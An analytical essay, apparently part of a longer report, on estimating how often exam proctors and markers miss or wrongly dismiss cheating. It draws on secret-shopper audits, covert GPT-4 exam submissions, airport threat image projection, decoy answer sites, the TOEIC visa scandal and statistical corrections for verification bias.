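Caveon does not report how many shoppers attempted each violation, which makes some of these figures hard to interpret. If every remote shopper left the camera's view, proctors challenged 69 percent of them, but if only 31 percent left, proctors challenged nobody. Without the counts, readers also cannot calculate the margins of error. For example, if 26 remote shoppers used a phone and 25 of them (96 percent) took photographs undetected, the exact 95 percent confidence interval would run from 80 to 99.9 percent. Even 80 percent would be a very poor result for the proctors, so the missing counts matter more for comparing violations than for the overall conclusion.

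Caveon's descriptions of the data also conflict. The press release places the exams in the United States, while Kim refers to several countries. The press release and Kim both say that over 90 percent of the scripted violations succeeded, but Foster uses a different measure in *Proctoring*, writing that shoppers broke the rules without being caught in over 90 percent of engagements. In one remote exam that Foster describes elsewhere, the shopper committed nine violations and the proctor noticed two, both of which ended in a warning. The success rate by violations was 78 percent, but the engagement as a whole could count as a success because seven violations went unnoticed, or as a failure because the proctor noticed any at all.

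Caveon also recruits the shoppers itself, and they write their own reports, according to its *Monitoring and Quality Assurance*. A shopper knows when a proctor intervenes but not when a proctor silently makes a note for later, so proctors may have noticed some of the "undetected" violations. They probably still missed most violations. Even if they silently noted as many as they openly challenged, they missed more than 80 percent.

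Caveon has a commercial interest in a poor result for ordinary proctoring because it sells Observer, a monitoring product that it presents as a better approach. Observer monitors an exam for signs of risk and calls in a human reviewer only when they pass a threshold. Foster concedes that Observer is not foolproof, but Caveon gives no figures for how many secret shoppers the product catches. Caveon has some reason to be accurate because its clients could check the shoppers' reports against their own records. But the clients are not a random sample of testing programs, and they may have hired Caveon because they already suspected a problem.

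I would not use Caveon's figures to estimate wrongful rejections, even if they were exact, because they measure whether a proctor notices a violation without help. A reviewer who has received an alert knows roughly what to look for and often where, and may catch much more.

The tests also put the exams at risk, because shoppers photographed live questions that later candidates could study if the photographs leaked. Caveon does not explain in its published accounts what happens to the photographs. A testing program could avoid this risk by giving shoppers retired questions, provided that the proctors can't tell them from live ones.

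### AI-written answers at the University of Reading

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested exam markers rather than invigilators. In summer 2023, they submitted 63 exam answers written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to five psychology modules at the University of Reading in England. The university had created accounts for 33 invented students, and the AI submissions made up about 5 percent of the total. The real students took these exams at home without supervision. The markers had no AI-detection software in the marking system and did not know about the experiment.

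The markers flagged four of the 63 submissions, so 94 percent passed without suspicion. The exact 95 percent interval for the share flagged is about 2 to 15 percent. Scarfe and colleagues counted a flag for any kind of poor academic practice, and only two of the four flags mentioned AI. All four were among the 46 sets of short answers rather than the 17 essays, but this would happen 27 percent of the time if the flags were distributed at random.

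On average, the AI submissions also scored about half a grade classification higher than those of real students. Only 16 percent of students did better than the median AI submission in their module. The AI did worse than most students only in the one final-year module, but that module had just three AI submissions.

Scarfe and colleagues do not report how often the markers flagged real students. If the markers flagged 6 percent of all submissions, the four flags would not show any ability to recognize AI. Even with the flag rate for real students, the researchers could not have calculated a false positive rate, because they did not know which of those students had used AI, and they think many had.

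The university treated the study as quality assurance rather than research, so it did not require the markers' consent. Senior managers approved the plan, and the university paid for the additional marking. The researchers explained the experiment to the markers afterwards and report that the markers were supportive. The study could in principle have affected real students too, because moderators at Reading consider the overall level of grades in a module, and a group of invented students with unusually high grades could make everyone else look slightly worse. Staged cases made up only 5 percent of the submissions, so the effect was probably small, but a study with many more would need to remove them before moderation.

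In an experiment from the same year, the markers did have AI alerts. Perkins, Roe and colleagues (2023), in *Game of Tones*, gave 15 academics Turnitin's AI-text detector and had them mark 22 AI-written submissions alongside genuine student work. The detector found AI-written text in 20 of the 22 submissions, and the academics reported 12 of them for possible misconduct. They therefore left at least eight of the 20 correctly flagged submissions (40 percent) unreported.

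This is close to a measurement of wrongful rejection, though for essays rather than exam recordings. With 20 cases, the confidence interval around 40 percent runs from 19 to 64 percent. Leaving a submission unreported is also not quite the same as rejecting an alert. Turnitin's detector attributed only about 55 percent of the experimental text to AI, so an academic may have believed the detector and still considered the evidence too weak to report.

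Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, later made covert submissions at ETH Zurich using two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They submitted each model's solutions to all eight exercises in two take-home algorithms exams, which more than 120 students also took. Only one grader became suspicious. GPT-4o narrowly failed both exams and o1-preview passed both. This is only a loose replication, because the researchers lightly edited the solutions, unlike those at Reading, and were mainly interested in the grades. Afterwards they told the graders and asked permission to use the results, a choice the markers at Reading did not have. All the graders agreed.

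Since the Reading and Zurich studies, AI models have improved a lot and markers have had more practice with AI-written text, so current detection rates could be higher or lower.

### Inserted images at airport checkpoints

Airports routinely do this kind of testing. Security officers who inspect X-ray images of bags hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the officer reports it, the software reveals that the threat was not real, and the passenger can go on. The airport also records each officer's hit rate, the share of inserted threats the officer finds. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

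Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that officers at one European airport detected an average of 88 percent of projected threats. They also asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images containing these threats. After correcting for their deliberate oversampling of missed threats, they found that 34 percent of the images looked unrealistic, either because the threat did not fit the rest of the image or because no terrorist would have put it there. Images of loose items in a tray looked unrealistic in 65 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for images of a bag.

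Unrealistic threats are probably easier to find, so the hit rate for real threats may be lower than 88 percent. If officers found all of the unrealistic threats, they found about 82 percent of the realistic ones. Undercover tests of entire checkpoints can produce much worse results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners. An inserted image tests only whether an officer recognizes a threat on the screen, whereas an undercover passenger also tests the search of the person and the rest of the screening process.

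An exam provider whose proctors review recordings could copy the airports by mixing in recorded sessions of staged cheating, much as Belzak and colleagues mixed in old sessions with planted false alerts. No undercover test taker would need to see live questions. But the staged sessions would have to look like current ones, including the same version of the exam, and the detector would have to process them and generate any alerts itself.

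The airport program also limits deception, because officers know that the software inserts threats, but not when. Proctors could likewise agree in advance to occasional test sessions without knowing which sessions are tests. Some might become more careful, but if the tests continued indefinitely, that extra care would be part of their ordinary behavior.

### Why rare cheating is easier to miss

Researchers who stage misconduct usually want as many cases as possible, but adding too many can change how reviewers behave. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and others, people searching images for targets missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer. People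 who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to dismiss ambiguous cases.

The best evidence from a real workplace comes from breast cancer screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the prevalence at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 X-ray cases with cancer and 50 without into the regular work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12 percent. They also raised more false alarms in the laboratory, 27 percent compared with 20 percent in their regular work, but the difference was not statistically significant.

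Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real, which would have reduced the misses in the clinic. If proctors also miss more when cheating is rare, mock exams like the one at Twente, where one in five students cheated, overstate how well proctors detect it.

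Evans and colleagues also took more care over consent than the researchers in the Reading study. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part but did not know which cases were part of the experiment. The researchers replaced the patients' names, kept the cases out of the official records, and told radiologists the truth only if they tried to file a final abnormal report. Exam providers would need a similar safeguard to stop a staged violation from triggering a real penalty.

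Researchers have also counted rejected AI findings in breast screening. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of those, AI had correctly marked the cancer and the reader dismissed it. The researchers could count these cases because they knew who had cancer. However, the study included a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, and readers who see fewer cancers might dismiss more of the AI's correct findings.

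### How many staged cases to add

Staged cases can make reviewers better at finding what researchers want to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search for a letter that appeared in 10 percent of the displays. For some students, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, all containing the letter, into the 250 ordinary ones, which raised the overall share to 25 percent. These students found more of the letters in the ordinary displays. In later experiments, the benefit was mainly for the kind of target that the researchers had added, and it seemed to come from targets being more common rather than from feedback. A study that stages a lot of copy-typing could therefore make proctors better at catching copy-typing while the study runs, even if nobody tells them how they did.

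Evans and colleagues kept this effect small by adding their cases slowly, so that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. An exam provider could do the same, but would need a very large number of sessions. The table uses the invented exam in which 1 percent of 10,000 sessions involve copy-typing. The detector catches 41 percent of those sessions and flags 1 percent of honest ones, and is assumed to catch staged copying at the same rate as real copying.

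| Staged cases per 10,000 real sessions | Sessions with copy-typing | Alerts that are true | Real sessions needed for 100 alerts on staged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 29% | – |
| 10 | 1.1% | 31% | 244,000 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 45% | 24,400 |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 82% | 2,440 |

With 10 staged cases per 10,000 sessions, proctors would hardly notice a difference, but the study would need 244,000 sessions to produce 100 alerts on staged cases. Raising the rate to 1,000 per 10,000 would reduce that to 2,440 sessions, but it would completely change the set of alerts proctors review.

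For a proctor who mainly responds to alerts, the share of alerts that are true probably matters more than the share of sessions with cheating. Even without staged cases, 29 percent of alerts are true in the example, so rarity may be less of a problem for reviewing alerts than for searching unflagged recordings. The experiments on rare targets do not settle this. The students in the letter search had no alerts. The radiologists did see marks from detection software, but Evans and colleagues do not report separate results for cases with and without marks. Researchers could also plant false alerts to keep the share of true alerts steady, about 99 for every 41 true ones in this example. In practice, they would have to guess the ratio, because the precision of real alerts is unknown.

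Adding too many staged cases could also harm honest candidates, because proctors who come to expect more cheating may accept more false alerts. The evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also raised false alarms, while Becker and colleagues found no such increase. In the example, about 10 more honest people per 10,000 sessions would be penalized for every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of false alerts that proctors accept. To protect them, a provider could have a second proctor who has seen no staged cases check each accepted alert before it leads to a penalty.

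## Misconduct confirmed by independent evidence

An exam provider can look for real cheats who were discovered independently of the alerts, and check what its proctors decided about them. Belzak and colleagues recommend both this approach and staged misconduct for future studies. Suppose a provider learns of 200 past sessions in which the test taker certainly copy-typed. If the detector raised an alert on 80 of them and proctors rejected 12 of those alerts, the rate of wrongful rejection among these cases is 12 out of 80, or 15 percent. The calculation is easy, but it is hard to learn about the 200 sessions in a way that has nothing to do with the alerts.

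### What counts as confirmation

In the strict sense needed here, evidence confirms misconduct if it would exist without an alert from the software and the people who judge it do not know whether the software raised one.

A provider that ignores the first condition can make its proctors look perfect. Suppose proctors accept 70 of 100 true alerts and reject 30. Investigators then question only the 70 people whose alerts were accepted, and 35 confess. The proctors accepted the alert in all 35 confirmed cases, so their rate of wrongful rejection appears to be zero, although it is really 30 percent.

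The second condition matters because an alert can influence an investigator as easily as a proctor. An investigator who knows about the alert may treat an ambiguous message or payment as proof of cheating, and one who also knows that a proctor rejected it may dismiss the same evidence. The proctor-confirmed cases that Niu and colleagues used to train Duolingo's detector don't meet this condition, because the proctors could see the software's findings.

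The evidence must be independent of the alert and also show that this person, in this session, did what the alert alleged. The table ranks five kinds of evidence on both requirements.

| Evidence | Would it exist without an alert? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Record of purchased answers | Yes, if it comes from the seller | The buyer may not have used them |
| Proof of impersonation | Yes, if it comes from documents or the impersonator | A match by face or voice software may be wrong |
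| Visit to a decoy answer site | Yes | The visitor may not have copied anything |
| Statistical evidence | Yes | Unusual answers can have an innocent cause |
| Confession | Seldom, because people usually confess after an accusation | Most cheats don't confess, and some confessions are false |

A customer list from someone who sells exam answers is good evidence, and it is nearly conclusive if the answer a customer bought also appears in that customer's exam. Impersonation can be established with the same certainty, but it is a different offense from copying. If a hired expert composes every answer without copying, a proctor is right to reject a copy-typing alert on that session. Confessions rank last because of how investigators usually get them. But a confession would rank near the top if it came from a test taker whom nobody suspected and included details that only a cheat would know.

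### Decoy answer sites

A decoy answer site is a web page that appears to offer exam answers but exists to record who visits it. Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments*, used a decoy site in two final exams for a free algorithms course that Microsoft Research India offered to engineering students. The students took the exams online, and the best could win an interview for an internship. The rules forbade consulting other websites or getting help from anyone.

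The researchers put all the exam questions on a public page and had Google index it, so that a student who searched for the exact text of a question would find the page first. Each question had a button that supposedly showed the answer but only simulated a page that failed to load. The researchers identified each student by a cookie, a small file that the exam platform had stored in the student's browser. They ignored visits after the exam, when a student might just have been curious.

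They also looked for plagiarism in the one question that required a written answer, by searching the web for odd phrases and comparing students' answers with each other. This showed, without any video, that two students had copied. Both had submitted a passage about cowbirds from an ornithology journal. The question was about "risky edges" in a network, and the bird paper was the top search result for that phrase.

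| | August 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Students analyzed | 404 | 199 |
| Visited the decoy site | 18 | 30 |
| Plagiarized the written answer | 84 | 16 |
| Did both | 2 | 3 |
| Identified as cheats by either method | 100 | 43 |

A visit proves with near certainty that someone used the student's browser to open a forbidden page during the exam, but not that the student copied an answer, since the page had none. If a proctor had rejected a copy-typing alert on such a session, we would know that the student had broken a rule but not that the alert was true. A provider could test for copying by putting a distinctive sample answer on the decoy page. If a test taker then typed that answer into the exam, it would prove the copying, whichever device had displayed the page.

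The lack of an identified visit to the decoy site is weak evidence that a student was honest. The researchers could not identify students who searched on a phone or another second device, and in August they could not match 5 of the 23 internet addresses that visited the site to any student. The decoy site and the plagiarism check also caught mostly different students. Across both exams, only 5 of the 100 students caught plagiarizing had visited the site from an identifiable browser, so counting every student without such a visit as honest would have misclassified the other 95.

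Companies use decoys too. The Markup's *A Network of Fake Test Answer Sites Is Trying to Incriminate Students* (2022) described sites linked to Honorlock, a remote proctoring company. Gizmodo reported around 12 such sites, five of them still active at the time. Sarah Eaton, who studies academic integrity at the University of Calgary, called the practice "entrapment". Her objection has some force, because the sites show a button offering the answer to students whose searches would otherwise have found nothing. But a student who searches for a question during a closed-book exam has already broken the rules before opening the site. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by recording visits without penalizing anyone, as Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues did. They told students in advance that the exam would include a research study and explained its purpose afterwards.

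The decoy visit also has to be hidden from proctors, because a company that includes it in the alert can no longer use it as independent evidence of whether the proctor judges alerts correctly.

### How few cheats confess

The same researchers ran a second experiment that shows how unreliable confessions are. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to guess facts about a website from its name alone. They told the workers not to visit the site, but its front page contained the answers, and they offered a one-dollar bonus for getting all five right. Server records showed that 390 of the 2,124 workers in the analysis had visited the site.

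The survey ended by asking workers whether they had visited the site, supposedly so that the researchers could filter out biased responses. Among workers who had cheated, 38 percent of the Indians and 20 percent of the Americans admitted it in the group with no additional instructions. In the group that had first typed out a promise not to visit other websites, 11 and 7 percent admitted it, although the difference for Americans was not statistically significant. The promise had no significant effect on how many people cheated, so anyone relying on confessions would have overestimated how well it worked.

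Fifteen workers admitted to a visit the researchers had not detected. They may have used a device the records missed, but on average they got only 1.3 of the five answers right, which suggests that most misread the question or clicked carelessly. An accused student has much more to lose than these workers, and may also confess falsely in the hope of a milder penalty.

Internet addresses alone did not identify everyone in the server records. About 10 percent of the 390 had visited from a different address than the one they used for the survey, so the researchers identified them by matching the time of the visit to the only person at that stage of the survey. This matching would be much harder in an exam that hundreds of people take at once.

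### Likely cheats in a licensing exam

Researchers often test statistical methods for detecting cheating on data from a computer-based licensing exam in which some test takers were suspected of seeing leaked questions beforehand. Many contributors to Cizek and Wollack's *Handbook of Quantitative Methods for Detecting Cheating on Tests* (2017) analyzed these data. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (Chen, Lu and Moustaki, 2019) uses a version with 170 questions and 1,624 test takers, after the removal of 12. The testing organization had combined statistical analysis with an investigation that drew on other information, and on that basis flagged 41 people as likely cheats and believed that 64 of the questions had leaked.

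The model that Chen and colleagues propose shows what statistical evidence of this kind consists of. It assumes that people who have seen a leaked question answer it correctly more often, and faster, than their other answers would predict:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty + δ

average log of response time = time the question demands − the person's speed − γ

The terms δ and γ apply only when a person with advance knowledge answers a leaked question, and are zero otherwise. Suppose δ is 1 and γ is 0.5 (both invented values). A person who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and would typically take 60 seconds, now has a 73 percent chance and takes about 36 seconds. One such answer could easily be luck, but a consistent difference between the 64 leaked questions and the other 106 would be hard to explain that way.

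The model attributes every departure from normal answering to advance knowledge, but an honest candidate would also do better and faster on the leaked questions if their preparation course happened to concentrate on the same topics. Chen and colleagues suggest checking the assumption against earlier exams with no leaked questions, which would help if the candidates and their courses had not changed.

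The publisher's description of the handbook says that statistical evidence often requires less of an inferential leap than more common evidence. That is fair when the alternative is a nervous glance on a video. Statistical evidence also meets both conditions for independence, because every test taker leaves answers and response times, and a statistician can analyze them without knowing about any alert. But the strength of the inference depends on the case, and cheats do not always score unusually well. In the August exam in India, the students identified as cheats averaged 30 percent correct, compared with 40 percent for the others, so a search for surprisingly good answers would have missed many of them.

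Chen and colleagues warn that the 41 labels "are not the ground truth". A flag is probably right more often than not, because the organization had more than statistical evidence. The absence of a flag is less informative. More than a third of the questions had supposedly leaked, yet the organization flagged only 2.5 percent of the test takers, and some of the others may have seen the same material.

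Like Duolingo's labels, these may also suffer from incorporation bias, because the organization may have chosen the 41 by the same unusual answers and fast responses that a new method looks for. *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education* avoided this problem by staging the cheating. Researchers can use the licensing exam's labels to show that a method finds the kind of person an investigator would suspect, but not to measure its error rate.

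### The TOEIC case

In 2014, the British government canceled thousands of visas because voice-recognition software had flagged the holders for cheating on an English test and human listeners had agreed. The case shows what can happen when an organization treats a reviewed alert as confirmed misconduct.

The test was the TOEIC (Test of English for International Communication), run by the American organization ETS (Educational Testing Service). Foreign students could take it to meet the language requirement for a UK visa. In February 2014, the BBC broadcast footage of people taking the speaking test in place of the real candidates, and of invigilators reading out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The best account of what followed is *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

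ETS used software to search the recordings of 66,471 speaking tests for voices that appeared under more than one name. The software flagged 58,464 of them, or 88 percent. Two trained listeners then checked each flagged case separately, confirming 33,735 and rejecting the other 42 percent. Their judgments were not independent of the software, because their task was to confirm or reject its matches, just as a proctor confirms or rejects an alert.

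ETS then looked at the overall pattern at each test center and reclassified some results to fit it. An honest candidate could therefore come under suspicion because others at the same center had cheated. ETS declared 33,663 of the UK tests "invalid", meaning it saw clear evidence of cheating, and 22,476 "questionable". It cleared only 2,222.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, canceled the visas of people with invalid results and for two years did not ask an expert whether the method was reliable. By March 2019, at least 11,356 people with an invalid or questionable result had left the country, 2,468 of them by force, although some may have left for unrelated reasons.

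#### Real fraud, uncertain individuals

Investigators found proof of organized fraud at three colleges in Manchester through unannounced inspections, computers and documents. A criminal group had charged about £750 for a test that normally cost £180 and supplied someone else to take the speaking part. Courts had convicted 25 people in this and similar cases by April 2019. The test scores also suggest fraud. About 92 percent of the people with invalid results had scored as fluent speakers, compared with 28 percent of those whom ETS cleared.

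Evidence that a center sold impersonation does not show that every candidate there bought it. ETS had classified all 2,039 tests at the Manchester colleges as invalid or questionable. The Home Office chose to prosecute the organizers rather than their customers, so the criminal trials did not settle which candidates had cheated.

Some results did not fit the accusations well. About 100 people with invalid results had speaking scores too low for a student visa, which is odd if they had paid for a fluent substitute. The Home Office replied that some other visas required only a low score. ETS also cleared only 93 people with the highest level of fluency, although a similar test from another company had many more top scorers. Some of the suspects may therefore have been honest people who spoke excellent English.

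An accused student could hardly use the recording to prove innocence. Some students obtained theirs and heard a stranger's voice, which could mean that they had sent a substitute or that someone had put their name on the wrong file. The files had lost their original time, date and location stamps, and criminals had run some of the centers that handled them.

#### Two estimates of the error rate

In 2015, an expert commissioned by the National Union of Students suggested that ETS might have wrongly classified up to 2,000 people. He assumed that the software could be wrong in up to 20 percent of cases and the listeners in up to 30 percent. Multiplying the two gives 6 percent, or about 2,000 of the invalid results.

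In 2016, the Home Office's expert estimated the figure at well below 1 percent, or fewer than about 350 people. He began with a 2 percent error rate from a trial of voice recognition on another ETS exam, then reasoned that the listeners must have removed most of the errors because they rejected 42 percent of the matches.

That high rejection rate is less reassuring than it sounds. If only 2 percent of the software's 58,464 matches were wrong, there were about 1,170 false matches, but the listeners rejected 24,729. Either they rejected more than 23,000 true matches, a wrongful rejection rate of about 41 percent, or the software made many more mistakes on this test than in the trial. The first explanation is possible because the listeners were supposed to reject any doubtful match. If the second is right, the expert's starting point was wrong. The rejection rate is consistent with both explanations,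 just as Duolingo's is consistent with its proctors releasing few cheats or many.

Both estimates also assume that the listeners could catch the software's mistakes. If a poor recording or two similar voices caused the software's mistake, they might well have misled the listeners too. Neither expert knew how accurate the listeners were or could listen to a significant number of recordings. ETS had not tried the method on TOEIC candidates known to be honest.

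The overseas tests can serve as a crude substitute for that group. ETS declared 534 of the 8,013 overseas tests invalid, or 6.7 percent. If all the overseas candidates were honest and the same error rate applied in the UK, ETS would have wrongly declared at most about 1,800 UK tests invalid. This maximum assumes that every UK candidate whose test ETS did not declare invalid was honest. Some overseas candidates presumably cheated, which would lower the figure. But 1,800 is not a safe upper limit, because honest candidates at corrupt UK centers probably faced a higher risk of error, as ETS adjusted results to the local pattern.

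#### Why the appeals did not settle it

In March 2016, judges found the government's evidence "narrowly" sufficient to require accused people to show their innocence. At a judicial review in January 2017, government representatives conceded that neither ETS's classification nor the expert evidence could prove on its own that a particular person had cheated, though the court allowed both to carry real weight. These rulings determined what the government could rely on in individual cases, but not how often ETS was wrong.

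The appeal outcomes do not show it either. The success rates here are calculated from the National Audit Office's counts of first-level appeals that a tribunal heard and decided up to March 2019.

| ETS's classification | Home Office won | Test taker won | Test taker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 3,399 | 2,664 | 44% |
| Questionable | 2,054 | 972 | 32% |
| Cleared | 110 | 78 | 41% |

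People with invalid results won their appeals most often, but they should have won least often if appeals measured innocence. This is probably because most appeals were formally about human rights, such as the right to family life. Appellants won 18 of the 28 cases decided in May 2018. Fifteen of the winners had a British child or spouse, and none of the 10 losers did.

The Home Office analyzed the reasons for its losses in only 385 early appeals. In 65 of them, the judges accepted that the person had taken the test honestly, and in 219 they found that cheating was not proven. If the judges were right, at least 65 people were wrongly suspected. The people in the 219 unproven cases could be innocent or guilty, like the California examinees whose cases did not meet the standard of proof. People who left the country without appealing are in neither group. Until December 2017, when the courts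 ruled that appeals from abroad gave too little protection, many people could appeal only after leaving.

In May 2019, the Home Office still considered the risk to innocent people small, relying mainly on its expert's estimate. The National Audit Office agreed that cheating had been widespread but concluded that nobody could say accurately how many people ETS had wrongly identified. Five years after the accusations, the government still had no evidence independent of the original voice matches for most of the people accused.

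### Careless and unlucky cheats

Even if the confirming evidence were always correct, confirmed cases would be a biased sample of all cheating. Cheats who are found out tend to be careless or unlucky, and someone who leaves a trail on the internet may be just as careless in front of a webcam. Proctors may therefore recognize cheating more often in confirmed cases than in cases that are never confirmed.

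Suppose a detector raises 1,000 true alerts, 300 on careless cheats and 700 on careful ones. Proctors reject 5 percent of the alerts on careless cheats and 40 percent of those on careful ones. Independent evidence later exposes 40 percent of the careless cheats but only 5 percent of the careful ones, regardless of what the proctors decided.

| | Careless cheats | Careful cheats | All |
|---|---|---|---|
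| True alerts | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Alerts that proctors reject | 15 | 280 | 295 (29.5%) |
| Cheats later confirmed | 120 | 35 | 155 |
| Confirmed cheats whose alerts proctors rejected | 6 | 14 | 20 (12.9% of those confirmed) |

The provider would measure a wrongful rejection rate of 13 percent, less than half the true rate. More cases of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

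An underestimate can still be useful if we know it is one. A provider that assumed its proctors hardly ever release cheats would learn that they release at least 13 percent of them. The figure is even more useful alongside an upper limit, such as the 13 percent for Duolingo's proctors under the revised guidelines. If confirmed cases gave a minimum of 10 percent, and proctors reject true alerts no more often than false ones, the true rate would be between 10 and 13 percent.

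This reasoning fails if the confirmed cheats are harder to catch on video than the others. For example, the police might seize the customer list of a service that transmits answers to a hidden earpiece. Its customers may look innocent on camera, so proctors might reject most of the alerts about them while catching nearly everyone who reads from a phone. The rate of wrongly rejected alerts among these customers would then overestimate the rate for cheats in general. Confirmed cases can therefore give either a minimum or a maximum, depending on how they came to light, and readers can't tell which if a study combines several sources without reporting them separately.

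The number of confirmed wrongful rejections gives a weaker minimum for the wrongful rejection rate, but one that does not depend on how typical the cases are. If proctors in the example reviewed 1,250 alerts, at most 1,250 were true, so the 20 known mistakes mean that at least 1.6 percent of true alerts were wrongly rejected. This is far below the actual rate of 29.5 percent, but it assumes only that the 20 people cheated in the way the alerts alleged.

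## Estimating errors without a perfect reference

An exam provider that investigates some of its sessions learns the truth only about those. Medical researchers have the same problem, because they can't biopsy every healthy person they scan. They have methods for correcting error rates when they have checked only some cases, and for estimating the error rates of several reviewers when they have checked none. These methods rely on assumptions that often fail in online proctoring.

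### Checking only some cases

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a clinic that scans 500 people for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Another 40 people have a biopsy despite a normal scan, and 5 of them have cancer. Among the people with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 percent.

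That figure is far too high. The clinic checked three quarters of the people with abnormal scans but only a tenth of those with normal ones, so most of the cancers that the scan missed are not in the data. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, which assumes that among people with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those who were not checked as in those who were.

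| Scan | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Share with cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7% | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 50 |

The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57 percent. The specificity rises from 58 to 91 percent. In real data from *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, the correction lowered the sensitivity from 97 to 86 percent.

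The same method works for proctors' decisions. In the first worked example, proctors accepted 105 alerts, of which 72 were true, and rejected 74, of which 8 were true. If investigators check every accepted alert and a random half of the rejected ones, they should find 72 true alerts among those accepted and about 4 among the rejected ones they check. Without a correction, the estimated rate of wrongful rejection would be 4 out of 76 true alerts, or 5 percent. But investigators check only half of the rejected alerts, so each wrongful rejection they find should count twice, which gives a corrected rate of 8 out of 80, or 10 percent.

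Begg and Greenes assume that the decision to check a case depends only on recorded facts, such as the scan result. If doctors also order biopsies for people who look ill but don't record that reason, the checked people are sicker than the others and the correction fails. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, recommend collecting as much information as possible about each case and using all of it to estimate the missing results. They also point out that researchers can't test the assumption with the data they have, because nobody recorded the facts that would disprove it.

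### ProctorU's unreviewed flags

In May 2021, ProctorU announced that it would stop selling services in which software flagged possible cheating and schools were left to review the flags. Inside Higher Ed reported that ProctorU had sold this package, its cheapest, on the condition that instructors would review the AI's reports. But ProctorU found that schools and testing authorities had reviewed only about 11 percent of flagged sessions, and it cited an audit at the University of Iowa, where the figure was 14 percent. The workload may be one reason, since ProctorU estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for 150 students can take nine hours.

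Accounts of the 11 percent differ. In the announcement, it is a share of flagged sessions, but in ProctorU's article for Times Higher Education, it is a share of recorded sessions. EFF quotes ProctorU as saying that about 10 percent of faculty members review the videos. ProctorU had a commercial reason to publicize a low figure, because it sells review by human proctors. But even if the true share was several times higher, schools left most flags unreviewed.

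EFF concludes that instructors were "clearly" punishing students without watching the videos. Some may have, but the figures do not show it. ProctorU's chief executive spoke of "record-and-ignore" proctoring, which suggests that many instructors did nothing with the flags.

A researcher could learn little about the software from the few reviews that took place. Suppose instructors reviewed 11 of every 100 flagged sessions and found cheating in 8. The Begg and Greenes method would estimate 73 cheats among the 100, assuming that cheating was equally common in the unreviewed sessions. But a busy instructor probably starts with the students who already seem suspicious, and the records don't show this. Without that assumption, the number of cheats could be anywhere from 8 to 97. Nor could the researcher use the reviews to estimate sensitivity. Instructors who review only flagged sessions can't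 find a cheat whom the software missed, so the software would appear to catch 100 percent of cheats.

### Random audits

A provider can avoid this by also checking a random sample of unflagged sessions. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) give the same advice for medical screening in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, and their data show why. They analyzed a study in which 403 men had three screening tests for prostate cancer, and doctors advised a biopsy for anyone with a positive result. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because a computer system had spotted a lesion. The basic Begg and Greenes formula would apply his result to the other 220 men, so it would estimate no cancers among them if his biopsy was clean and 220 if it found cancer.

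Random audits need to be large when cheating is rare. In the example with 10,000 sessions, the detector flags 80 of the 100 copiers, which leaves 20 among the 9,821 unflagged sessions. The table shows the possible results if a provider investigates every alert and 500 randomly chosen unflagged sessions, and always reaches the correct conclusion.

| Copiers found in the audit | Probability | Estimated sensitivity |
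|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 67% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 58% or less |

The true sensitivity is 80 percent, but the provider has about a one in three chance of concluding that its detector misses nobody. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent, but they calculated that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70 percent.

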